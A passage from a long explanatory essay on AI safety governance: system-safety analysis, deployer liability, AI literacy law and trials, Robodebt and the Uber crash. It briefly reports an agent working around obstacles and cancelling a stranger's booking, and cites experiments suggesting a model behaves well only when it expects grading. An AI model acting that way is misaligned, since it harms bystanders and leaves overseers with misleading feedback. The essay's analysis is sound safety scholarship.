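- its goals must include limits on harm;
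- it must be able to act on the process;
- it must be able to see what state the process is in;
- it must have an adequate model of how the process behaves.

The authorities had the power to act, but they relied on illegitimate information, did not understand how a false accusation affects a household, and had no safeguard to prevent one. A more accurate risk score would have reduced the number of false accusations, but only the government could have given a fair hearing to the families who were still falsely accused.

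Courts have started to assign responsibility in a similar way. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) describes *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which an airline's chatbot gave a customer misleading information, although the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity, but the tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible. A deployer decides which tasks a chatbot handles, which documents it uses and whether a customer can reach a person, and the model's developer usually sees none of these decisions.

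The argument is harder to sustain for general-purpose agents. An aircraft part goes into one kind of aircraft, but an agent that can use a browser, a mailbox and a payment system brings the same tendencies to a bank, a clinic and a gym. If it tends to work around obstacles, it will do so in all of them, and each deployer would have to discover this separately. The developer can study the tendency once and change it for everybody. On this view, the more general a system is, the more of the hazard comes from the system itself, and the less sense it makes to leave safety to the organisations that deploy it.

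Dobbe replies that generality is itself the hazard. In his 2025 response to the International AI Safety Report, he calls "Safe General-Purpose AI" an oxymoron and borrows Leveson's phrase "the curse of flexibility". Software lacks the physical limits that steel imposes on engineers, so people keep adding functions until nobody understands what it should or should not do. For many safety-critical uses, he would choose a simpler model or no AI at all.

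This is sensible advice for a hospital or a power grid. It helps less with the agent from the previous section that cancelled a stranger's gym booking, since nobody would have labelled that task safety-critical. The comparison with weather forecasts is also weaker for agents, because pilots have time to notice a bad forecast and respond, whereas an agent may act before anybody looks. So the objection is partly right, because where a tendency is the same in every setting, the developer has the best chance of controlling it. But it is still up to the deployer, and sometimes a regulator, to decide whether to keep a general-purpose agent away from a dangerous task or deny it the power to delete records.

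### Six lessons that organisations fail to learn

If the analysis should include management, it helps to know how management tends to fail. Kroll and colleagues draw six "unlearned lessons" from past disasters and match each with habits they see in AI companies and their customers.

| Lesson | A past case | How it appears in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Poor risk perception | NASA lost sight of the temperatures at which the shuttle's seals were safe | People treat a benchmark score as proof of safety |
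| Incentives | Boeing suppressed safety work on the 737 MAX | Firms reward releases and growth, and safety reviewers have no veto |
| Permanent rush | The US Navy cut safety work from the submarine *Scorpion*'s overhaul | Firms race each other and ship test versions that others come to depend on |
| No bad news | Silicon Valley Bank changed its risk model after an unwelcome result | Managers route research on harms through lawyers and publicists |
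| Safe parts do not make a safe system | Chernobyl | Certifying a model takes the place of governing its use |
| Kicking the can | The fatal Uber self-driving crash of 2018 | Suppliers leave users to catch the errors |

The bank is the most instructive of the less familiar cases. Its risk staff ran an internal test which showed that a rise in interest rates would badly hurt its bonds, and they responded by changing core assumptions in the model. The test had correctly identified the risk. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss, depositors rushed to withdraw their money and it collapsed. A company that adjusts a safety evaluation after an AI model fails it would repeat this mistake.

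The six lessons are limited as evidence because the researchers started from disasters and looked back for causes. Many organisations hurry, reward growth and dislike bad news without suffering a disaster, and the table leaves them out. Without them, nobody can tell how much a culture of rushing raises the risk. The causes in individual cases can also be uncertain. Investigators never established why *Scorpion* sank, so the shortened overhaul is only a possible cause. The lessons are best read as a list of things to check. Whether a stronger safety culture reduces harm is a separate question with its own evidence, and Kroll and colleagues warn against treating culture as software that an organisation can install.

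Computing itself offers one encouraging example. Large internet companies use site reliability engineering to keep their services running. Managers agree in advance how much failure they will tolerate, and if a service exceeds that "error budget", engineers can delay the launch of new features. Leaders can overrule them, but doing so has consequences, including a written review afterwards. The organisation has thus decided whose objection counts before a dispute begins, which is what the Challenger engineers lacked. This works partly because companies lose customers when services break down. Companies have less reason to constrain themselves when the harm falls on people who are not their customers, and for such cases Kroll and colleagues look to regulation.

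### From "everything matters" to a method

General statements that AI is "sociotechnical", or that models, screens, staff, incentives, laws and history all matter, may leave a manager unsure what to do. System safety offers a practical procedure, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson developed from her accident model. The analyst names the losses to prevent, works out who controls what, and looks for the particular actions that could lead to those losses. Rismani and colleagues set out the steps, which might run as follows when applied to the wrongful arrest of Angela Lipps in Fargo.

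| Step | In the Fargo case |
|---|---|
| Name the losses, the hazards and the boundary of the analysis | Loss: an innocent person goes to jail. Hazard: police treat a face match as proof of who committed the crime. Boundary: both police departments, the prosecutor and the software |
| Draw who controls whom, and what feedback each receives | West Fargo runs the search and passes on a name. A Fargo detective seeks a warrant. A prosecutor reviews the file |
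| List the actions that would be unsafe, and in which circumstances | Seeking a warrant when the searched photograph came from a fake identity card and nothing else links the person to the crime |
| Ask how each unsafe action could come about | The detective believes that the search used the bank's surveillance photographs |

It follows that every match must be sent with the photograph that produced it, and that nobody may seek a warrant based on a match until they have compared that photograph with the surveillance pictures. This requirement is much narrower than "improve the culture", and it does not depend on a better algorithm. The table was written with hindsight, so the value of the method depends on whether a team would have written the last row before anybody was arrested.

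Rismani and colleagues tried the procedure on three systems: a linear model that warns of sepsis in premature babies, a learning algorithm that sets insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They found that the steps were usable but needed adapting, because AI models can be opaque, their abilities uncertain and their outputs complex, and because people disagree about what counts as harm. For example, an artist and a software company may disagree about whether an image generator has wronged anyone, whereas everyone would count a plane crash as a loss. The case studies show that analysts can apply the procedure to AI, but not that teams who use it have fewer accidents.

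The procedure also doesn't help managers set priorities, which is where most of them want help. STPA produces a list of hazards without estimating how likely each one is, because Leveson distrusts probability estimates for complex systems and argues that nobody can know them. A clinic that finds twenty hazards and can deal with only five must still judge which to address. Adding a safeguard for each might not help either, because, as the sociologist Charles Perrow argued, extra controls make a system more complicated and so create new ways for it to fail. Kroll and colleagues side with Leveson, who accepts added controls if engineers derive them from an explicit model of the system, but prefers to redesign the system to remove the hazard. This preference is consistent with the hierarchy of controls, though the redesign could apply to a warrant procedure as easily as to a machine.

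### Risks from advanced AI

Kroll and colleagues exclude some risks from their subject, though their method does not require it. They decline to treat AI as a potential disaster in its own right or to consider dangers from technology that nobody has built yet, and they object most when discussion of these risks distracts from systems already in use. They see the people who study such risks as an influential group with a narrow set of technical solutions. Their worry about distraction is reasonable, because money and talent are limited and the Dutch scandal harmed families.

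Hazard analysis is meant to find accidents before they happen. Rismani and colleagues, for example, examined how an insulin algorithm still in development might hurt patients. In their version of STPA, a "controller" can be a person, an organisation or an algorithm, so the method can also cover an AI agent that pursues an aim nobody gave it. An analyst can ask what the agent can act on, who would notice if it acted badly, and who could stop it in time.

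Dobbe's conditions require a controller to see the state of the process it controls, which is the hard part of the problem. The o3 experiments give reason to fear that a model might behave well only where it expects to be graded. Its overseers would then get misleading feedback just when they relied on it most. System safety was built to study this kind of failure, which occurs in the feedback loop between a machine and the organisation around it.

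It is uncertain how far the analysis could go with a very capable agent, because people have to list the unsafe actions and may fail to imagine what a system more able than themselves would try. Leveson's definition of a hazard offers some help. Under it, the analyst assumes the worst conditions the surroundings could produce, so the analysis does not depend on predicting what will probably happen. A bank that cannot predict what an agent will attempt can still require a second approval before any agent moves money, and the agent's developer can test whether it tries to get round that rule.

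## Educate users, or change the rules they work under?

A bank that requires a second approval before an AI agent moves money has to decide who gives the approval, what that person needs to know, and what happens to them if they get it wrong. People who agree that engineers alone cannot make AI safe disagree about where to start. Some would start by teaching the clerk who approves transfers what the agent does badly, and by giving her and the bank's customers a say in how the bank uses it. Others, who suspect that a training course mainly gives the bank somebody to blame, would start by making the bank pay for the agent's mistakes and letting it work out how to prevent them.

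### What an AI-literate person can do

The most widely used definition of AI literacy, from Long and Magerko's *What is AI Literacy?* (2020), describes it as a set of competencies that lets people evaluate AI critically, communicate and collaborate with it effectively, and use it as a tool online, at home and at work. They drew on 150 documents, including university syllabuses, opinion polls and research on popular misconceptions, and organised the results around five questions: what AI is, what it can do, how it works, how people should use it, and how people perceive it.

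One of the more modest competencies is recognising that a product uses AI at all, which many people fail to do. Programming is not on the list because most people who deal with AI will never need to code, and requiring it would put learners off. The competency most relevant to safety is knowing which problems AI handles well or badly, and using that to decide when to rely on a person instead.

Long and Magerko also warn that widespread misconceptions about AI among citizens can lead to misdirected regulation. By their reasoning, a country that neglects AI literacy may end up with worse rules too.

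Knowledge of AI's weaknesses goes out of date quickly. In 2020, Long and Magerko could reasonably write that people were still better at most tasks requiring creativity, emotion, social interaction or the transfer of knowledge between fields. Teaching that list today would mislead students. Teaching people how to find out what a particular system gets wrong should stay useful for longer, though it is harder to do. The framework sets out what experts think people should know, but Long and Magerko did not test whether people who know it make fewer mistakes. Researchers have since run trials on that question.

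### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

Hardly any useful system is free of risk, so somebody has to decide how much risk to accept. The argument for giving citizens a say starts from this need for a decision, and it does not depend on how much they know about AI.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a hospital uses AI to screen 10,000 people for a cancer that 100 of them have. On a strict setting, the software finds 90 of the cancers and sends 200 healthy people for a biopsy. On a lenient setting, it finds 95 and sends 600. An engineer can measure all of this and may later improve both settings. But choosing the lenient setting means accepting 80 more needless biopsies for each extra cancer found, and an engineer can't judge whether that is worthwhile just from knowing how the software works. She would also need to weigh one person's fear and pain against another's life, and the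 patients have at least as good a claim to make that judgment as she does.

In *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in *Science*, Lazar and Nelson (2023) apply this reasoning to AI as a whole. At the time, large companies were reportedly investing in AI safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing products. Lazar and Nelson argue that no group of experts should decide alone which risks count, which harms matter and which values AI should serve. They call instead for a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies the technology together with the people and institutions around it.

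The philosopher Shannon Vallor and the design researcher Ewa Luger question the British government's plans for its 2023 AI Safety Summit in *A shrinking path to safety*, an essay for the Edinburgh Futures Institute. One aim of the summit was to stop people from using AI to cause "significant harm", and Vallor and Luger ask which technical experts can judge what makes a harm to you significant. The summit also left out systems considered "low risk", and they ask for whom the risk is low. They quote Rousseau's remark that people can live tranquilly in dungeons too, to show that safety can conflict with justice, liberty and democracy.

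Their historical examples are good reasons to consult more kinds of expert, but they don't support the claim about authority. Engineers designed seat belts and crash-test dummies around the average male body, which left women at greater risk, and they calibrated pulse oximeters in a way that missed dangerously low oxygen levels in patients with darker skin. In both cases the engineers lacked knowledge, and better dummies and calibration would fix the faults without anyone settling a dispute about values. The claim about authority needs cases like the cancer screening, where everyone can agree on the facts and still disagree about what to do.

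Critics worry that the wider definition of safety changes the subject. In Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, Mike Solana of the investment firm Founders Fund complains of a "purposeful confusion of terms" that puts threats to human civilisation alongside complaints about diversity in generated pictures. He has a point. Almost everyone agrees that human extinction would be unacceptable, so the knowledge we lack about preventing it may be mostly technical. But people can still disagree about very large questions of value, including how small a chance of catastrophe is worth accepting for benefits such as new medicines, and who may take that chance on everyone else's behalf.

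The argument is sound, but it offers little guidance on procedure. According to the Stanford Center for Ethics in Society, a workshop that Lazar co-organised at Stanford did not settle exactly what role community groups should play in AI's development. Citizens can also have a say through a parliament that passes laws and a regulator that enforces them. Someone could therefore accept all of Lazar and Nelson's reasoning and still choose to spend any additional money on inspectors rather than teachers.

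### Estonia teaches a whole age group

Estonia has one of the most ambitious national programmes for AI education, but its students had started using AI without it. In *Student engagement with AI tools in learning*, Granström and Oppi surveyed 15,631 school students in 2024 about how they used AI. About 90% of those in upper secondary school had used it for learning, according to *Tehisaru ajastul ei tohi ükski õpetaja jääda üksi* (2026), an article in the Estonian teachers' newspaper Õpetajate Leht. Ten months later, 47% of teachers still said they had never used AI in their work.

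The government's response, AI Leap, began in 2025 and is named after Tiger Leap, which put computers into Estonian schools in the 1990s. The pilot year covered 154 upper secondary schools, with about 20,000 students and 4,900 teachers, and the state and private companies split its €4 million budget equally, according to Apolitical's *AI Leap*. Teachers got premium versions of ChatGPT and Gemini first. They also meet in groups once or twice a month to work out how to teach with the tools, according to Markeviciute's (2026) admiring commentary, *A technorealistic approach to AI literacy in Estonian schools*.

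Students use an application that OpenAI and the University of Tartu built on ChatGPT. If a student asks for an essay on the Greek gods, ordinary ChatGPT writes one, while the school version first asks what the essay is for and whether she is short of time. Educational psychologists wrote 19 criteria for good tutoring, such as prompting students to catch their own mistakes, and the programme continually tests the application against them.

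ERR News' *Students may not be interested in using AI developed with state participation* reported that the law did not permit the programme's application in schools and that students did not want to use it. Parliament changed the law in December 2025, and students got access in late January 2026. So the country that relies most visibly on education had to change its rules before the lessons could begin.

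The results published so far concern take-up. By March 2026, 7,700 students had activated accounts. Just under half of them used the application each week, or fewer than one in five students in the pilot. Take-up was higher among teachers, 71% of whom had activated their premium accounts, up from 59% in December. The number of teachers using them weekly rose from 1,456 to 3,523. In a survey that spring, 95% of nearly 800 teachers said they used AI at work, but they were taking part in the programme's own study and may have been unusually enthusiastic. Piret Oppi, who manages the programme, warns in the same newspaper article that using AI often is not the same as being ready to teach with it.

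Smaller inquiries suggest that the programme reaches some schools much better than others. *Tehisaru* (Õpetajate Leht, 2026), based on interviews with 22 students and 11 teachers in five schools, describes the gap between the schools as the biggest surprise. In some schools, people did not know how to create an account or change a password. *Noored tahavad tehisaru kasutamiseks selgeid kokkuleppeid* (Õpetajate Leht, 2026) covers discussions with 950 students at 18 schools. The students, who had already been offered education, also asked for clear agreements on when they may use AI.

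The University of Tartu is running a large randomised trial with Stanford University and OpenAI, and expects findings by the end of 2026. The trial should show whether the application helps students learn. It will be less informative about safe use, because a student who writes better essays with the application's tutoring may still accept an ordinary chatbot's answers at work without question. Any benefit may also come partly from the application's design, which would make it a technical success as much as an educational one. OpenAI supplies the model it is helping to evaluate, so an analysis by researchers with no stake in the product would be useful.

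Estonia is expanding the programme before the results are in. Eurydice's *Estonia* (2025), an official summary with later news attached, reports that the programme is spreading through general and vocational education in the 2026/27 school year. Estonia has been more careful with younger children, and primary schools must wait for an impact study, according to the programme's chief operations officer in the Irish Examiner's *Oireachtas committee hears how Estonian schools use AI app*.

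AI Leap commissioned and published a list of 12 risks by ethicists at the University of Tartu. The list includes the familiar worries about cheating and data breaches, as well as the risk that schools will have legal duties to protect students and teachers without enough means or control to fulfil them. This last concern is the main complaint of people who distrust education as a remedy.

### What European law requires of employers

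The European Union has tried to make AI literacy a legal duty. Article 4 of its AI Act applies to developers, which the Act calls "providers", and to deployers. The duty took effect in February 2025, and lawmakers rewrote it in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force on 27 July 2026.

| | Original Article 4 | Article 4 since 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | Developers and deployers | Developers and deployers |
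| What they must do | Take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", a sufficient level of AI literacy among staff and others who operate AI on their behalf | Take measures to support the development of AI literacy among the same people |
| Level that people must reach | "Sufficient", without a definition | None that the organisation has to guarantee |
| What public bodies must do | Nothing under this article | The Commission and member states must support organisations, and the Commission must publish practical examples |

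The amendment kept the duty on companies, although some accounts suggest that it moved the duty to governments. Under the new text, providers and deployers "shall take measures", and public bodies gain duties of their own. The confusion probably comes from an earlier draft. In November 2025 the Commission proposed turning the duty into a task for itself and the member states, as a guide by SAIG explained at the time. *EU AI Act* (2026), by the German learning platform AI Campus, also interprets the final law as keeping companies responsible.

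*The Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing by the law firm Bristows, describes the change as a shift from requiring an outcome to requiring effort. That is fair, though the *EU AI Act* originally required only a company's best efforts. The larger difference is that the law no longer refers to a level that staff should reach. If a clinic's receptionists all clicked through a free online course and learned nothing, an inspector could have asked under the old text whether their AI literacy was sufficient, but under the new text the clinic can reply that it took measures.

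The lawmakers' reasons, given in the regulation's preamble, are that a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and imposed costs on small firms in particular. They do not mention that the duty was also unclear. According to 9am, a website for freelancers, a training industry had grown up around the undefined phrase "sufficient level", and even a freelancer drafting a proposal with an AI assistant counts as a deployer. A vague duty on millions of small businesses may well produce little besides certificates.

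The Act sets stricter requirements for deployers of high-risk systems, who must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But the same amendment postponed most of the high-risk rules until December 2027. For now, the part of the Act on users' knowledge is one of its least demanding.

### The person nearest the accident

People who put rules first think that educating users is often worse than ineffective, because it implies that users should have prevented the harm. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish gave this worry a name in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure she had limited control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. Elish developed the idea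 from older accidents, including the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009.

A crash in Tempe, Arizona, has become the standard example for AI. On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car belonging to Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The US National Transportation Safety Board later reconstructed the final seconds:

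| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | The car's sensors detected Herzberg. The software then classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and lost track of her path each time it changed its classification |
| 1.2 seconds | The software recognised an imminent collision, but Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency response, to avoid reacting to false alarms |
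| 0.2 seconds | The car sounded an alert and began to slow down |
| 0.02 seconds | The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, took hold of the steering wheel |

Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians outside a crossing. It had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while the car drove itself, and a few months earlier had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. The remaining operator had to watch the system alone for hours, though she rarely needed to intervene.

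Vasquez was also streaming a television programme on her phone. The board named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It said the contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against their complacency, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also criticised Arizona's lack of oversight.

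In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber as a company. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, and three years later she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She was partly to blame, which is consistent with Elish's idea. The complaint is that the law punished the person with the least power over the design, while those who chose the delay, the single operator and the disabled brakes faced no charges.

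Training would have been an odd remedy, because Uber already prohibited operators from using their phones. Cameras in the cars recorded whether operators obeyed, but managers rarely watched the recordings. A more attentive operator might well have saved Herzberg's life. But people are bad at staying attentive for hours with nothing to do, and a company that relies on their perfect attention is unlikely to get it by lecturing them.

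### A reviewer is not a safeguard by default

Governments make the same kind of plan when they require a person to oversee an algorithm. The legal and technology scholar Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some prohibit fully automated decisions. Others require that officials be free to overrule the algorithm, or that their involvement be "meaningful".

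Green finds two flaws in policies that require people to review algorithms' decisions. First, on the evidence he reviews, people are generally unable to do what these policies expect of them. (Trials that measure reviewers' performance have their own difficulties.) Second, if reviewers cannot catch the errors, requiring review lets agencies use algorithms that they otherwise could not defend, and lets them blame the official who signed the form when something goes wrong. An ineffective safeguard can therefore do more harm than having none, because without it the agency might have had to abandon the algorithm.

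Before an agency uses an algorithm, he would require it to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision at all, and to produce evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works in practice. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan. In Fargo, the department would have to test whether unit commanders actually catch bad facial recognition leads before it relies on their approval. This standard is demanding, and many existing human decisions would not meet it either. If a city rejects an algorithm for lack of proof, the decision goes back to officials whose error rate nobody has measured.

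### Fix the person or fix the system?

The most general version of the argument comes from behavioural science. In *The i-frame and the s-frame*, Nick Chater and George Loewenstein (2022) distinguish policies that try to change individuals (the "i-frame") from policies that change the rules and incentives they act under (the "s-frame"). Both had spent years advising on i-frame policies, which include education, reminders and "nudges" such as automatic pension enrolment with an opt-out. They now believe they and their colleagues helped lead public policy astray.

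Chater and Loewenstein argue that policies aimed at individuals tend to have small effects, and that discussing them draws attention and support away from changes to the system. Companies that would lose money from such changes therefore have an interest in encouraging the discussion, which is how Chater and Loewenstein interpret the oil company BP's promotion of the personal "carbon footprint". The distinction between changing individuals' behaviour and changing the system applies fairly easily to AI.

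| Problem | Change the individual | Change the system |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon emissions | Ask people to calculate their own footprint | Tax carbon |
| Arrests based on a face match alone | Teach detectives what a match can prove | Have judges refuse warrants that rest on a match |
| Bad advice from a medical chatbot | Teach patients to list all their symptoms | Make the company liable for the harm |

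The claim about lost support has some experimental backing. In *Nudging Out Support for a Carbon Tax* (2019), David Hagmann, Emily Ho and Loewenstein ran six experiments and found that people were less willing to back a carbon tax when they could also choose a nudge towards green energy. The effect disappeared when the researchers told participants how little the nudge would achieve and made the tax seem less costly. So one remedy is to keep educating users but be honest about how much education can do.

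Nobody seems to have run the equivalent experiment for AI, and education could either weaken or strengthen support for stricter rules. A citizen who attends a course on facial recognition may conclude that the police now have the problem under control, or she may learn that people have been jailed over a false match and write to her representative. Chater and Loewenstein's argument is strongest where the people offering the education also stand to lose from stricter rules, so a developer that responds to every failure by publishing another user guide deserves some suspicion.

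### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a better test than most because the software did what officials wanted and harmed people who had not chosen to use it. The software was not AI in the modern sense. From 2015, the government compared the incomes that welfare recipients had reported each fortnight with the annual incomes in their tax records. If a recipient did not explain a discrepancy, the system divided the annual income evenly across the fortnights and calculated a debt.

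An invented example shows the error. A woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting that she earns nothing. Her annual income is A$13,000, which averages A$500 over 26 fortnights. The system therefore treats her as having hidden A$500 in each of the 13 fortnights when she was out of work. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight, she appears to owe A$175 for each of those 13 fortnights, or A$2,275 in all. She owes nothing but now has to prove it, perhaps with payslips from an employer that closed years ago.

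When Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, he found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. In 2023 a royal commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" and found that government lawyers had warned as early as 2014 that averaging income in this way was inconsistent with the law.

A training course would probably not have helped. Some recipients did keep payslips and dispute their debts, but they did so one at a time while the system kept sending letters to others. Some frontline staff already knew the debts were wrong and told their managers. A better calculation would have solved the problem, but senior officials had deliberately chosen the bad one because it promised large savings. The failure lay with people who could have stopped the scheme but thought they had good reasons not to ask whether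 it was lawful.

But advocates of education can also cite Robodebt. The law already required the government to base debts on what people had earned in each fortnight, yet for years the government kept using averages. In 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that averaging could not establish a debt. The department neither appealed against his decisions nor changed its practice. It gave way only in 2019, after lawyers at Victoria Legal Aid brought test cases in the Federal Court. The rule began to protect people once someone with the skill to understand the calculation, and the money to go to court, forced the government to defend it.

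### Rules need people who can apply them

Every remedy that changes the rules still depends on competent people. Green's plan needs officials who can tell good evidence of effective oversight from bad, and a public that can question them. To refuse a warrant based on a face match, a judge has to notice that the detective's "identification" came from one. Vallor and Luger, who are not technocrats, accept that the British government needs a lot of technical expertise to govern AI. If Long and Magerko are right that misconceptions lead to misdirected regulation, a country whose voters misunderstand AI may get strict rules against the wrong things.

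The usual answer is that this takes a few thousand well-trained specialists, not a general programme of education. An agency can hire specialists, test them and give them authority, which nobody can do with the whole public. Liability also gives companies a reason to find out what works. If training prevents expensive mistakes, a bank that has to pay for those mistakes will train its clerks even without Article 4. If training doesn't prevent them, the bank will spend the money on a second check or a simpler system. On this view, the law should set how much companies pay for harm and let them choose how to prevent it, because they can compare the options.

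Liability works only when victims can tell that they were harmed, trace the harm to someone and afford to sue. Robodebt's victims mostly faced debts too small to justify hiring a lawyer, and many paid. A job applicant rejected by an algorithm may never learn that one was used. AI literacy can strengthen the rules here, because people who know that software may have been used to assess them can ask for an explanation or find others in the same position. Liability can also make companies less open, because a company that expects to be sued may stop recording its near misses, and then neither its engineers nor its regulator can learn from them.

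Whether rules or education should come first depends on who controls the hazard. Uber's engineers could have removed the one-second delay and its managers could have kept a second operator, so pressure on the company would have addressed more of the causes than more training for Vasquez. Australian ministers could have ended Robodebt quickly. In such cases rules should come first, and education should go to the people who enforce them. But a woman who asks a chatbot about her chest pain at midnight has no employer to train her and no colleague to approve the answer, and a court could compensate her only after she was harmed. Liability might still push the developer to build a chatbot that asks better questions. Until it does, her safety depends partly on knowing when to call an ambulance.

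## Does teaching people change how they use AI?

Teaching fairly reliably changes what people know about AI, and in some trials it also changed what they did. There is much less evidence that it helps them tell good advice from bad, which is the skill the woman with chest pain needs. A lesson that makes her distrust everything a chatbot tells her might stop her from believing a false reassurance, but it might also make her ignore correct advice to call an ambulance. The main trials measured knowledge, behaviour or errors, but none measured harm.

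### A few minutes of reading

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested a very short lesson on 36 students in their final year of school in Estonia. They randomly assigned 17 to read a brief introduction to ChatGPT. The other 19 read a longer text that also explained how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it well, with screenshots of real mistakes. The longer text took an average of 3.4 minutes more to read. Each student then saw eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's answers, four of them wrong, and decided each time whether to use the answer.

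Overall, students accepted 52.1% of the wrong answers. Those who had read the longer text accepted 48.7% and the others 55.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But students who had read the longer text also rejected 36.8% of the correct answers, compared with 19.1% in the other group, and that difference was statistically significant. The longer text seems to have changed students' behaviour for the worse.

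The trial had too few students to show that such texts fail. Its averages are compatible with anything from a 27-percentage-point cut in over-reliance to a 13-point rise. Puppart and Aru cite earlier experiments with better results, including one by Morrill and Noetel (2023) in which a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. They suggest that people may trust the simulated AI systems in those experiments differently from a chatbot they already use.

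Rejecting bad advice did these students little good, because they still had to solve the puzzle themselves. They rejected a wrong answer 69 times and then found the right one only 22 times. Rejecting a correct answer did more harm than it would in real life, because the researchers removed ChatGPT's answer from the remaining options, which guaranteed a mistake. A lesson about AI's weaknesses does not teach students the mathematics they need, and people who can't do a task have few ways to act on their doubts about the AI's answer.

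### Better judgement or general distrust?

Signal detection theory, developed in the 1950s for tasks such as spotting aircraft on radar, offers a way to describe what went wrong. It separates two things a lesson might change. Sensitivity is how well a person distinguishes right advice from wrong, and response bias is how readily she accepts advice, whether right or wrong.

The usual measure of sensitivity is called d′ ("d-prime"):

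d′ = z(share of right advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)

Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Someone who accepts right and wrong advice equally often has a d′ of zero, however much advice she accepts.

In this invented example, a clerk sees 100 right and 100 wrong answers from an AI tool. The table compares her decisions before training and after two different courses.

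| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Bad decisions in total | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any course | 80 | 50 | 70 | 0.8 |
| After a course that only makes her suspicious | 63 | 31 | 68 | 0.8 |
| After a course that improves her judgement | 80 | 31 | 51 | 1.3 |

Both courses cut over-reliance from 50 to 31, but the suspicious clerk now rejects 37 right answers instead of 20, which cancels nearly all the gain.

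The suspicious clerk does even worse if the tool is more accurate. If 180 of the 200 answers are right and her habits stay the same, she makes about 46 bad decisions before any course, 73 after the course in suspicion and 42 after the course in judgement. In experiments, researchers usually make at least half of the advice wrong so that they can observe enough mistakes. This makes lessons that only teach people to reject advice look more effective than they would be with a more accurate tool.

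With this theory in mind, Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested a direct call for distrust. Their 131 participants sorted pictures, either telling photographs from AI-generated images or assigning geometric shapes to categories by rules they had to work out. They first worked alone, then received advice from a supposed AI in a later session. The advice was right about 90% of the time at first, got steadily worse until it was right less than half the time, and then recovered. The researchers told everyone that the AI was good but could make errors. They also urged one randomly chosen group to stay cautious, treat their intuition as a clue to mistakes and decide for themselves when to rely on the advice.

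The next table gives the acceptance rates from both studies, with a rough d′ calculated from each group's averages.

| Study | Group | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puppart and Aru | Brief introduction | 80.9% | 55.9% | 0.73 |
| Puppart and Aru | Longer text on AI's limits | 63.2% | 48.7% | 0.37 |
| Peters and Scharlau | Neutral instructions | 85.9% | 46.0% | 1.17 |
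| Peters and Scharlau | Call for distrust | 85.1% | 44.2% | 1.19 |

The Estonian text appears to have made students more suspicious but no more discerning. Their d′, a measure of discernment, fell, although with 36 students that may be chance. The instruction to be distrustful changed very little. Peters and Scharlau's own analysis measured how much the advice improved people's sorting. It found that the sceptical group gained slightly less from correct advice and was at most slightly better protected from wrong advice. The instruction helped in only one of their four experiments.

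A few sentences urging caution are a weak form of teaching, because they give people no way to check an answer. But some warnings have been more effective, according to the title of *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*.

### Two hours of practice

In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) tried a more ambitious lesson at a French middle school. In a two-hour workshop, students aged 13 to 15 learned how language models produce text and why a fluent answer can be wrong. Then, in small groups, they practised reading a prompt, predicting whether it would get a satisfactory answer, trying it, judging the result and revising the prompt if necessary. None of the exercises resembled the later test.

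Two days afterwards, 76 students who had attended and 40 who had not each solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. Half of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed, and the researchers did not tell the students this.

| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a prompt that lacked information | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a good prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
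| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a poor prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average score for final answers, out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

This study is the best evidence that a short course can change what young people do with a chatbot. Students who attended challenged poor prompts more often, without becoming significantly more likely to reject good ones, and asked follow-up questions about twice as often. They could also replace a good prompt with their own without losing marks, whereas the other group's answers tended to get worse when they did this. The study used the quality of final answers to measure errors, and found a modest improvement.

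It is less clear that the workshop sharpened students' judgement. Their d′, a measure of how well they told good prompts from poor ones, was 0.53 with the workshop and 0.28 without, but the difference was not statistically significant. Clerc and colleagues suggest that the workshop mainly helped students act on problems they had noticed. That would still be useful, because a student who half suspects that an answer is incomplete and asks another question may be better off than one who is certain of it and does nothing.

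The study's design is a reason for some caution. Which classes attended depended on the school timetable, so the groups may have differed in scientific ability from the start. The analysis excludes another 27 students who attended the workshop but missed the test. The comparison group had no lesson, so part of the effect might come from adults giving the subject two hours of attention.

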